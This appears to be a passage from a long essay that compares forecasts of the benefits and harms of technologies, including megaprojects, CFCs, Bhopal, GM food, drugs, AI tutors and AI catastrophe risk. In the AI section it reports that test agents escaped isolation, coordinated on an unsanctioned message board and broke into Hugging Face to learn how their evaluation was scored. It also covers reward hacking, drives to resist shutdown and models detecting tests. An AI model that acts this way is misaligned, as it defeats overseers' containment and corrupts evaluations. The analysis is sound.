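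Benefits were still easier to foresee. For roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, the average benefit forecast was within 6 per cent of the result. This may be partly because a benefit cannot fall short by more than 100 per cent, while a cost can triple. Flyvbjerg and Bester blame the forecasting errors on optimism and sometimes on deliberate misstatement.

They found both cost and benefit figures for only 327 projects, and they suspect that managers of bad projects release less data, which would make the true errors larger. But honest forecasts could also produce some of the pattern. Suppose a ministry has estimates for ten railways, all really worth the same, and the errors are random. It will build the ones whose estimates happen to be too high, and those will deliver less than estimated even though nobody was biased.

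The study also counts only financial costs, so it would include a taxpayer's overpayment for a tunnel but not the loss to a neighbour whose well runs dry because of it. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner extended the data to more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. They reported that 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. These percentages make the record look worse than it is, because a project that narrowly misses any one target counts as a failure.

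### Forecasts of what caution will cost

When a government restricts a product, the cost of the rule is roughly what people lose by doing without the product or using a more expensive one. Officials who overestimate that cost will be too lenient. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared official forecasts with later studies of 28 rules, mainly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts overestimated total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

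Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's working paper on 25 of these rules, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), explains some of the errors. Officials rarely allow for inventions that a rule may prompt, and even simple changes can make a large difference. One proposed limit on a toxic chemical in beef was expected to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

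But officials also overestimated the reduction in pollution or exposure for nine of the 25 rules, and underestimated it for four. The steel industry, for example, spent far less than expected on making coke ovens safer, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that the two main federal agencies underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. The count of 14 to 3 therefore exaggerates how far officials overstate the cost of regulation.

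The sample is itself biased, because it includes only rules that somebody had chosen to study afterwards. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which economists favor but few regulations use, and officials had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. More recently, the Environmental Protection Agency reappraised its mercury rule for power plants and found that it, too, had cost much less than forecast. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) adds that forecasts of benefits are uncertain, because some of the improvement might have happened without the regulation.

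Public projects cost more than forecast while regulations cost less, which is odd because technical progress ought to make both cheaper. A likely explanation is that the figures come from people with something to gain. A railway's promoters want its cost to look low, while the regulated industries that give regulators much of their data want the cost of a rule to look high. Both errors favour whoever wants to build or sell, as Jasanoff would expect, but self-interest explains them at least as well as a shared faith in progress.

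### Counting missed harms and false alarms

The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection of missed harms. The first volume, in 2001, had 14 case studies, and *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds more, including leaded petrol and the mercury that poisoned people who ate fish from Minamata Bay in Japan. In many of these cases, somebody gave a warning and the authorities did little for years. One of the agency's twelve lessons is to examine a product's claimed benefits as systematically as its risks, which is close to Jasanoff's advice.

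The editors mostly picked cases because people had missed a harm, so the collection can't show how often people miss harms. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, a critique of the first volume, makes the related objection that many unforeseen effects have been good. It notes that nobody predicted how useful aspirin would become or that Alexander Fleming's carelessness would lead to penicillin.

For the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67 per cent confident that the risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows.

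| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

In two of the four false alarms, American officials held back a product. They required warning labels on saccharin and were slow to allow irradiated food. In the other two, they encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return, and set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, and a few developed a paralysing nerve disease. So one of the rare agreed cases of excessive precaution involved the overuse of a medical technology.

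Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed harms. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of their count, arguing that they had called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The count also leaves many cases unsettled, and if all of them proved to be needless restrictions, there would be 36 false alarms instead of four. The true number is probably well below 36, partly because some of the products in those cases were never restricted, but the count cannot show how far below.

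Their definition also leaves out alarms that did damage without regulatory action. For example, the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism counts as an unregulated alarm, although it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of government decisions, but it makes the study less useful as evidence about whether people in general exaggerate harms.

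### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, was looking for a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Midgley chose a chlorofluorocarbon, and in 1930 he demonstrated its safety by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. He was right that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. It made refrigerators safer, as he had intended, and it also proved useful in spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics, which he had not been looking for.

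The harm came from the same stability that made the gas safe in a kitchen. Since almost nothing in the lower air breaks the molecules down, they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and loses it in a second reaction. It can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

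Chemists worked out this cycle only in the 1970s, so even a careful assessor in 1930 would have missed it. As late as 1973, James Lovelock, who had measured the gases over the Atlantic, wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". Molina and Rowland published their warning the next year. After that, people could still say they were unsure how bad the damage would be, but they could no longer say they were unaware of the danger.

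Scientists then underestimated ozone loss. The United States banned most chlorofluorocarbon sprays in 1978, but between 1979 and 1984 successive National Research Council reports cut the predicted eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent in a decade. These figures are not directly comparable, because the forecasts were global and the measurements covered one region in one season. But the models had left out the reactions on icy clouds that caused the Antarctic loss.

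Early official forecasts also overestimated the cost of giving the gases up. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a, but according to the working paper by Harrington and colleagues, most new American cars with air conditioning have used it since 1991. Together, the two errors made keeping chlorofluorocarbons look wiser than it was. HFC-134a then became a problem too, because it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase it down.

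### Bhopal

People knew about the danger at Bhopal before the disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction heated the liquid until about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped over the city. Thousands of people died, though official and unofficial counts differ widely, and hundreds of thousands were injured.

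Union Carbide knew how toxic the chemical was. Inspectors from the American parent company had listed serious hazards at the plant in 1982, and a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, had published warnings of a disaster. On the night of the leak, the tank's refrigeration was off, the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was disconnected, and the scrubber meant to neutralise it was inadequate. A risk assessment based on the plant's design would have counted on all three safeguards.

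The forecast of benefits had also been wrong, and that error made the accident more likely. Indian farmers bought much less of the pesticide than the company had expected. The plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff and maintenance. Analysts who assessed sales and safety separately would have missed this connection.

After the Bhopal disaster, some companies stopped storing the chemical and made it only as they needed it. The industry launched a voluntary safety programme, and in 1986 Congress required American factories to report their toxic releases to the public. None of these changes addressed Jasanoff's complaint about moving a technology into a very different industrial culture. In *Bhopal's Trials of Knowledge and Ignorance* (Jasanoff, 2007), she adds that the production process moved easily from West to East, while the victims struggled to get relief from Indian or American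 courts. What they knew about their own illnesses carried little weight in official medical records or in law, so much of the harm went uncounted even after it had happened.

Her chapter *Restoring Reason* (2009) argues that what people learn from a disaster depends on national politics. It also depends on whom they blame. Union Carbide said a disgruntled worker had sabotaged the tank, which would be a reason to guard such tanks better. Critics blamed the plant's design and the cuts, which would be a reason not to keep so much poison near a city. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities*, a later paper on the ethics of the case, puts most of the blame on the company and on the national and state governments.

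According to *Corporate Killing* (Jones, 2016; first published in 1988), officials assured the public that such a disaster could not happen in an advanced industrial country. In August 1985, a toxic leak at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital. The plant kept storing methyl isocyanate in bulk for about another 25 years.

### Fears that did not come true

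The biologists at Asilomar feared that engineered bacteria would escape and spread disease. In 1979 American researchers tested one version of this fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. Together with the safety record that Berg and Singer described, this result is good evidence that joining genes was much less dangerous than some had feared.

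The general worry that dangerous microbes could escape from laboratories was sounder. In 1978 a British medical photographer died of smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, and a year later anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed more than 60 people. Neither microbe had been genetically engineered. But gene splicing can also make a virus more dangerous, as Australian researchers found by accident in 2001, when a mousepox virus with an added gene killed even some vaccinated mice. That virus did not escape. People still dispute whether the Covid virus came from a laboratory, and if an engineered virus caused the pandemic, gene splicing's safety record is far worse than it otherwise appears.

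Studies have also not supported fears that approved genetically modified foods would be toxic. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and compared health records in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, allergies or several other conditions that it could attribute to the foods. Such a comparison could miss a small effect, which might be easier to detect in livestock because they eat far more of these crops than people do. In 2014 Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young examined industry data on more than 100 billion American farm animals, from before and after the crops became common in feed, and found no sign that the animals' health had worsened.

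It was still reasonable to check. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soya beans, then found that the beans contained the nut's main allergen. It abandoned them before they reached the market. An assessment is supposed to catch such problems, though a critic could also call this a near miss.

The promoters were partly wrong as well. The National Academies committee found no sign in American national data that genetic engineering had made yields rise faster, although it accepted that insect-resistant crops had reduced losses where pests were bad. A review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) found an average yield gain of 22 per cent, with larger gains in developing countries. The opponents' most frightening forecast did not come true, but weeds resistant to the main herbicide did spread across American farms, as some critics had predicted.

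### Why harms are harder to see

Even an honest company will usually find a benefit before it finds a harm, because it knows which benefit to look for. If it tests a painkiller on 3,000 people, it will measure pain in all of them. Suppose the drug also causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance of even one case in the trial is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

The company will therefore probably see no cases, and may put a single case down to bad luck. Among a million later patients, there will be about a hundred cases. If the drug instead makes heart attacks slightly more common among old people, who already have many, their doctors may never notice.

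Money makes the difference larger, because no one earns a living by finding the harm unless a government, a university or a lawyer pays them. The victims may live far apart and not know they have anything in common.

Sometimes, though, the harms are concentrated and the benefits are spread thinly. The Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), a collection of evidence for the British government's chief scientific adviser, gives the example of electric light, which ruined candle-makers. They knew what they were losing, but the people who could now read in the evening had no reason to organise. The collection also notes that private research often returns much more to society than to the company, so a company's forecast may miss most of the good its invention does. Well-organised losers can also exaggerate harms, as when American dairy farmers helped persuade Congress to tax margarine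 in 1886, partly by presenting it as unwholesome.

If this explanation is right, forecasts will favour new technology only when its supporters are better organised than the people it threatens. That is common for chemicals and drugs, but not true of every technology.

### Liking a technology and thinking it safe

Psychologists have found another reason people may misjudge risk. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. Those who thought a technology very beneficial tended to think it safe, and the link depended on whether they liked it overall. One would expect the technologies in actual use to show the opposite pattern, with greater risks accompanying greater benefits, since people usually give up things that are both dangerous and useless.

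Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments in 2000. In the first, people linked high benefit with low risk more strongly when they had to answer quickly. In the second, people read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Information about only the benefits often changed their view of the risks, and vice versa.

In 2022, Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the second experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong link, so the main effect looks reliable. But they did not replicate the finding that telling people a technology had few benefits made them think it riskier.

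For Jasanoff's purposes, this helps explain how a company can make a product seem safer by advertising its benefits, without offering any evidence about safety. But a campaigner can also make the same product seem less useful by describing its dangers. Most of the participants were students or online volunteers. Slovic and colleagues found a similar link among British toxicologists, so expertise doesn't fully protect against the effect, but a quick rating on a questionnaire is very different from a formal risk assessment.

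### What happened to approved drugs

Medicines provide a fairer sample than disasters or alleged false alarms, because researchers can start with every drug approved in a given period and see what happened next. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32 per cent), a serious safety problem led to a new warning or a withdrawal, though only three were withdrawn.

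So regulators often missed a harm, but seldom one bad enough to reverse their decision. This is partly because a drug can stay on sale with a severe warning, and because the study could count only harms that somebody had found. The finding still suggests that the typical missed harm is modest, at least where the law requires careful testing.

Benefits have not obviously been easier to foresee. Courtney Davis and colleagues (2017) looked at all 68 uses of cancer drugs that European regulators approved from 2009 to 2013. For 39 of them, there was no evidence at approval that patients would live longer or better. After at least three years on the market, 33 of the 68 still lacked such evidence. Regulators had often relied on indirect signs, such as shrinking tumours. That can be defensible when patients are dying and have few alternatives, but it is a clear example of holding benefits to a lower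 standard of evidence in a field where the law demands proof.

The record therefore supports Jasanoff's claim about who receives the benefit of the doubt better than it supports a general claim that harms exceed forecasts. Promoters' figures tend to err in their own favour, by 39 per cent on the cost of the average public project, while people who feared engineered bacteria and genetically modified food overestimated the harm. No study gives a comparable average for harm to health or the environment. Such an average might mislead, because most missed harms seem to be small but a few are very large. Damage to the ozone layer affects everyone, so a regulator who was right about hundreds of other refrigerants would not make up for being wrong about one that causes it.

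## How the benefits and harms of AI are weighed

Railways, refrigerants and medicines have records long enough to check old forecasts against. AI's record is short, but researchers have already tested some of its promised benefits, and in July 2026 it caused a harm that people had predicted for years. Jasanoff has commented on AI mostly in interviews, talks and short essays, but some of her remarks are specific enough to compare with this record.

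### What Jasanoff has said about AI

In August 2026 an interviewer asked Jasanoff how society could think carefully about the risks and benefits of technologies such as AI and gene editing. She replied, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, that these technologies seem to move too fast for anyone to take stock, partly because "we have emphasized innovation ahead of concerns for the greater good". She often criticises the presumption in favour of change, and here she adds that people chose the speed. Earlier that year, Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* reported a conversation about AI, intellectual property and the environment in which she cautioned against assuming that invention serves the public good.

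Jasanoff came closest to her claim about evidence in the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024). She said that people link AI with extinction but rarely explain how it would happen, whether by machines seizing nuclear arsenals or by people losing the capacity to think. The promises are much more specific, she said, and this "imbalance in the imagination" troubled her. She added that in America "the promise discourse tends to drown out the fear discourse", and that the country puts money into speeding technology up and neglects ways to slow it down.

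Jasanoff's complaint about vague threats puts some of the responsibility on the people giving the warnings, since an official can hardly investigate a danger that nobody has described. The complaint was fair to make about newspapers and films, but not about the specialist literature. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, had already divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into six steps in 2022 and estimated a probability for each. Many promises about AI are vague too. For example, people who say it will cure disease seldom explain which disease or how.

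Jasanoff's remark that promises drown out fears does not fit American public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. But the experts have more say in what companies build. Her point about brakes also has some support. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that about 2 per cent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. However, papers are a poor measure of spending, and nobody knows what the right share would be.

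The podcast also has a good example of framing. Susan Murphy, a Harvard statistician, described algorithms that send suggestions or nudges to people with health problems, and said her team worried about overburdening them. Jasanoff approved, but asked whether a country with an obesity problem should also discuss how Lunchables, a brand of packaged snack meals, get into children's lunchboxes. An assessor could find the algorithm safe and effective without considering the food industry.

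In her 2023 essay *What worries us about AI?*, published by Harvard Kennedy School, Jasanoff wrote that Americans are usually free by law to develop a technology until its risks become "palpable". She thought this worked for self-contained products such as vaccines and self-driving cars but would not work for AI, which has too many uses and changes too quickly. Vaccines are a poor example, because American law requires a licence before anyone can sell one.

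That spring the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, had asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics called the pause unworkable and said it would hold back useful technology. Jasanoff disagreed with both sides. She argued that six months is a trivial delay and that its value depends on what people do with it. Biologists had used their 1974 moratorium to claim that they alone should regulate their research, and then defined the problem too narrowly. She therefore rejects the presumption in favour of change, but she does not ask for a general presumption against it.

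At a University of Chicago event soon after the release of ChatGPT, Jasanoff said it is a trap to think that technological progress is always good and needed, and recommended "deliberate slowness". UChicago News' *How do we define human rights in the age of A.I.?* reports that she also questioned whether technological ways of doing democracy are necessarily better. Harvard STS Program's *Conference on AI & Democracy* (2023), which announces a conference at the programme she directs, goes further, stating that arguments for innovation and industrial dominance "have foreclosed wider debate" in the United States. Jasanoff did not sign the announcement, so it is weaker evidence of her view.

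### How others have applied her ideas

Several writers have used Jasanoff's concept of sociotechnical imaginaries to study AI. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares late-2024 essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He argues that the two companies use much the same rhetorical strategy to present a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complains that companies keep promising AGI within months or weeks, and that this promise biases debates about what AI is doing now.

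Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities. They argue that all three camps treat AI's course as predetermined, which narrows the options governments consider. But in their own evidence, MIRI wants an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, and DAIR wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems, so both must think that people still have a choice.

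They also cite better evidence for an agenda default, a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The four governments wanted different things from AI, but all described it as disruptive and inevitable, which leaves them little reason to ask their citizens whether they want it.

In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that the European Union's AI Act contains a hidden view of the future. The Act sorts systems by whether their risk is unacceptable, high, limited or minimal, and Fry objects that these labels imply a probability nobody has calculated and a judgement about whose interests matter. The second objection is stronger, because the Act's classes depend largely on what a system is for, such as hiring or policing. Legislators could draw up these classes without calculating probabilities,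 but they still had to decide what to protect.

These studies are reasonable evidence that companies and governments have a desired future in mind. They cannot establish whether anyone has been too ready to believe in the benefits, because that requires comparing the expected benefits with actual results.

### Three trials of AI tutors

AI's promoters are especially confident that it will improve teaching. In a 2023 talk, Sal Khan, the founder of the online teaching charity Khan Academy, said AI would probably bring the biggest improvement education had ever seen. He cited a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that personal tutoring raised results by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 98 per cent of an ordinary class.

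Bloom's figure was already doubtful. In 2020 Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average gain of just over a third of a standard deviation. A careful forecaster would have started from that average and asked whether software could match it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 give some evidence on whether it can.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reports a test of eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 60 per cent of it. The stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

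A forecaster could have roughly predicted this result from a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria. Students there used a chatbot in after-school sessions, again with teachers in charge, and their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations in six weeks. However, that trial mainly concerned English. Google was testing its own product in Sierra Leone, which is a reason to want an independent repeat.

In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low found only small gains from Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar without the tutor, which students seldom used. This too was foreseeable, since Laurence Holt had pointed out in *Education Next* in 2024 that only about 5 per cent of students used online mathematics programs as much as the makers recommended. Khan's prediction was about what a tutor could do for pupils who used it, but most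 schools have many pupils who won't.

In the third trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues studied classes taught by 30 instructors at an American university and found harm. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. Grades depend partly on who marks them, and 30 instructors is a small sample, but the effect is large.

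In 2024 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had reported a warning sign from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than other students, but scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely avoided the loss. A forecaster who knew this would have feared harm from a chatbot, but might reasonably have expected a tutor built into a course to be safe.

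The benefits of AI tutors could therefore be known in a limited sense. Researchers knew what to measure because everyone knew what the tutors were for. But the results depended on whether teachers supervised the pupils and whether the pupils used the tutor at all, and the largest of the three gains was about an eighth of the one Khan had cited. Schools had begun using Khan Academy's AI tutor in 2023, three years before the Tennessee results. Wildavsky would have defended this early use as learning by trial, and a school can easily stop using a tutor that doesn't work. But a school might never have noticed that its pupils' grades were lower than they should have been unless it compared them with a similar group.

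### A forecast harm that happened

For many years, computer scientists commonly dismissed as speculation the idea that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many such remarks in order to rebut them. Michael Littman, for instance, likened AGI safety work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars, and called its context "absurdly speculative". They also repeat a good reply to Ng, that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

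Littman had a point in 2015, because nobody could build the systems needed to test precautions. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of some of its agents, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

In August, the independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California has since sued the company over it.

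For some time, this harm had been speculative only in some senses. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described a more modest mechanism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A system rewarded for meeting some measure may find a way to meet it without doing the job. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, might stop looking. By 2025 METR and others had caught models cheating on tests in much this way. So before July 2026 the harm had a known mechanism and some minor precedents, but no serious case and no agreed probability.

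The incident strongly supports the 2016 forecast and fulfils Omohundro's prediction about breaking into other machines. METR's finding about motive is a reason not to treat his other predictions as confirmed, since agents can try to learn how a test is scored without trying to survive, copy themselves or gain power. The break-in is also little help in estimating how often such incidents will happen. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so they were more likely to attack something than agents doing a company's accounts, and nobody has published a count of comparable evaluations that ended without an incident.

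The incident leaves open whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That would require systems that people could not stop, and people did stop these ones. But there is now less reason to trust that isolating test agents will prevent harm. The incident also provides some of the detail that Jasanoff found missing in 2024.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials usually have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a review by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If officials act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

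More testing does not fully solve the problem because, according to the report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Toxicologists have trouble extrapolating from rats to people, but their results do not depend on whether the rats recognise that they are being tested.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) add in *Dark Speculation* that drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Doctors can recognise liver damage and count the cases, for example, so regulators only need to find out how often a given drug causes it. With frontier models, analysts cannot even list the events whose probability they might need to estimate. Stirling would call this ignorance. Carpenter and colleagues propose reducing it by having some people write detailed scenarios and having insurers estimate how likely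 and how costly they would be.

Whether acting too early is as bad as acting too late depends on the measure. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction when the companies hold most of the evidence, as tobacco companies once did. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report. This is a good approach for mild measures, because a useless reporting rule wastes some time and legislators can repeal it. It doesn't help officials decide whether to ban training larger models, since they would have to adopt the ban before they had the evidence, and it might prevent a disaster or delay a cure.

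The report reviews risks and does not weigh them against benefits. It is sensible to review risks separately, but a government that wanted to compare them with the benefits would need an equally careful review of what AI companies promise.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of catastrophe?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate this probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement,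 which they think gains false authority when people express it as a number.

Track records can't be used to decide whose judgement to trust about rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million, both estimates will nearly always fit what has happened so far. Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

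Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3 per cent, while people with excellent records in general forecasting put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 per cent. The median was 10 per cent on a narrower question, which covered only cases where this happened because people could not control the AI. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many of the answers were loose impressions.

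Price replies that officials have to use rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options. He also thinks the acceptable probability of a harm this large should be very low. As a crude upper limit, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. For eight billion people, even that limit allows 800 expected deaths. On this argument, the disagreement in the tournament hardly matters, because both estimates are far above the limit. A probability of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths, and 3 per cent implies 240 million.

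Price's reply is a reason to take the danger seriously, but a government also needs to know how much a given policy would reduce it. Suppose officials consider restricting who may publish powerful models. If that cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves eight million expected lives. But the restriction could also concentrate control in a few companies and so raise the chance by the same amount, adding eight million expected deaths. Nobody has a track record for this estimate either, and it is unclear even whether the policy would lower the risk or raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against policies like this, and much weaker against research and monitoring, which are unlikely to raise the risk.

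Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society because firms, hospitals and governments change slowly. People would then have time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents, misuse and inequality seriously. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and does enormous damage, a speculative risk, by which they mean that we do not know whether the true risk is zero.

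Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further observation soon brought the estimate close to zero. For AI, they would pay for research to reduce the uncertainty and for resilience measures, which limit damage from many causes.

But the astronomers had seven years and knew that more observations would settle the matter before the asteroid arrived, whereas nobody knows whether that will be true of AI. The safety of the "normal technology" policy depends largely on whether warnings come early enough and whether companies act on them. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence for both sides. It was a warning that came before anything worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they also rely on ordinary security measures to keep AI under control, and here those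 measures failed.

Another reply is that AI is moving faster than expected. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals were already adopting chatbots much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Forecasters have also underestimated progress in capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the general forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is further evidence that such forecasts are unreliable, but the error does not support people who expect plenty of time.

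### Present harms and future ones

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had made a similar complaint that spring in reply to the call for a six-month pause. They wrote that the real harms come from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

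Some present harms are very serious. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deeply into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The harm was real, and parents had been complaining for years, but officials had not believed them. Like the victims at Bhopal, the parents had too little power to get others to accept their evidence.

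Price answers the editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of harm. Early decisions about a technology can limit what people can do later, he argues, so neglecting either kind is likely to make the other harder to deal with. He also objects that *Nature* dismissed the concerns of leading computer scientists without comparable expertise. This is fair, but a legislator with time for only one bill still has to choose which harm to address. Setting a low bar for taking a danger seriously does not settle how much attention it should get, which was Nordmann's concern about speculative ethics.

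The complaint that concern about existential risk displaces concern about AI's immediate harms appears to be wrong about the public. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and they remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The complaint could still be right about research money or ministers' time, which the experiments did not measure.

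The distinction between "actual" and "doomsday" harms also becomes less useful as AI improves. The July break-in both harmed Hugging Face and provided evidence about future harms, so an official would have had trouble assigning it to either category.

### When fears are believed too easily

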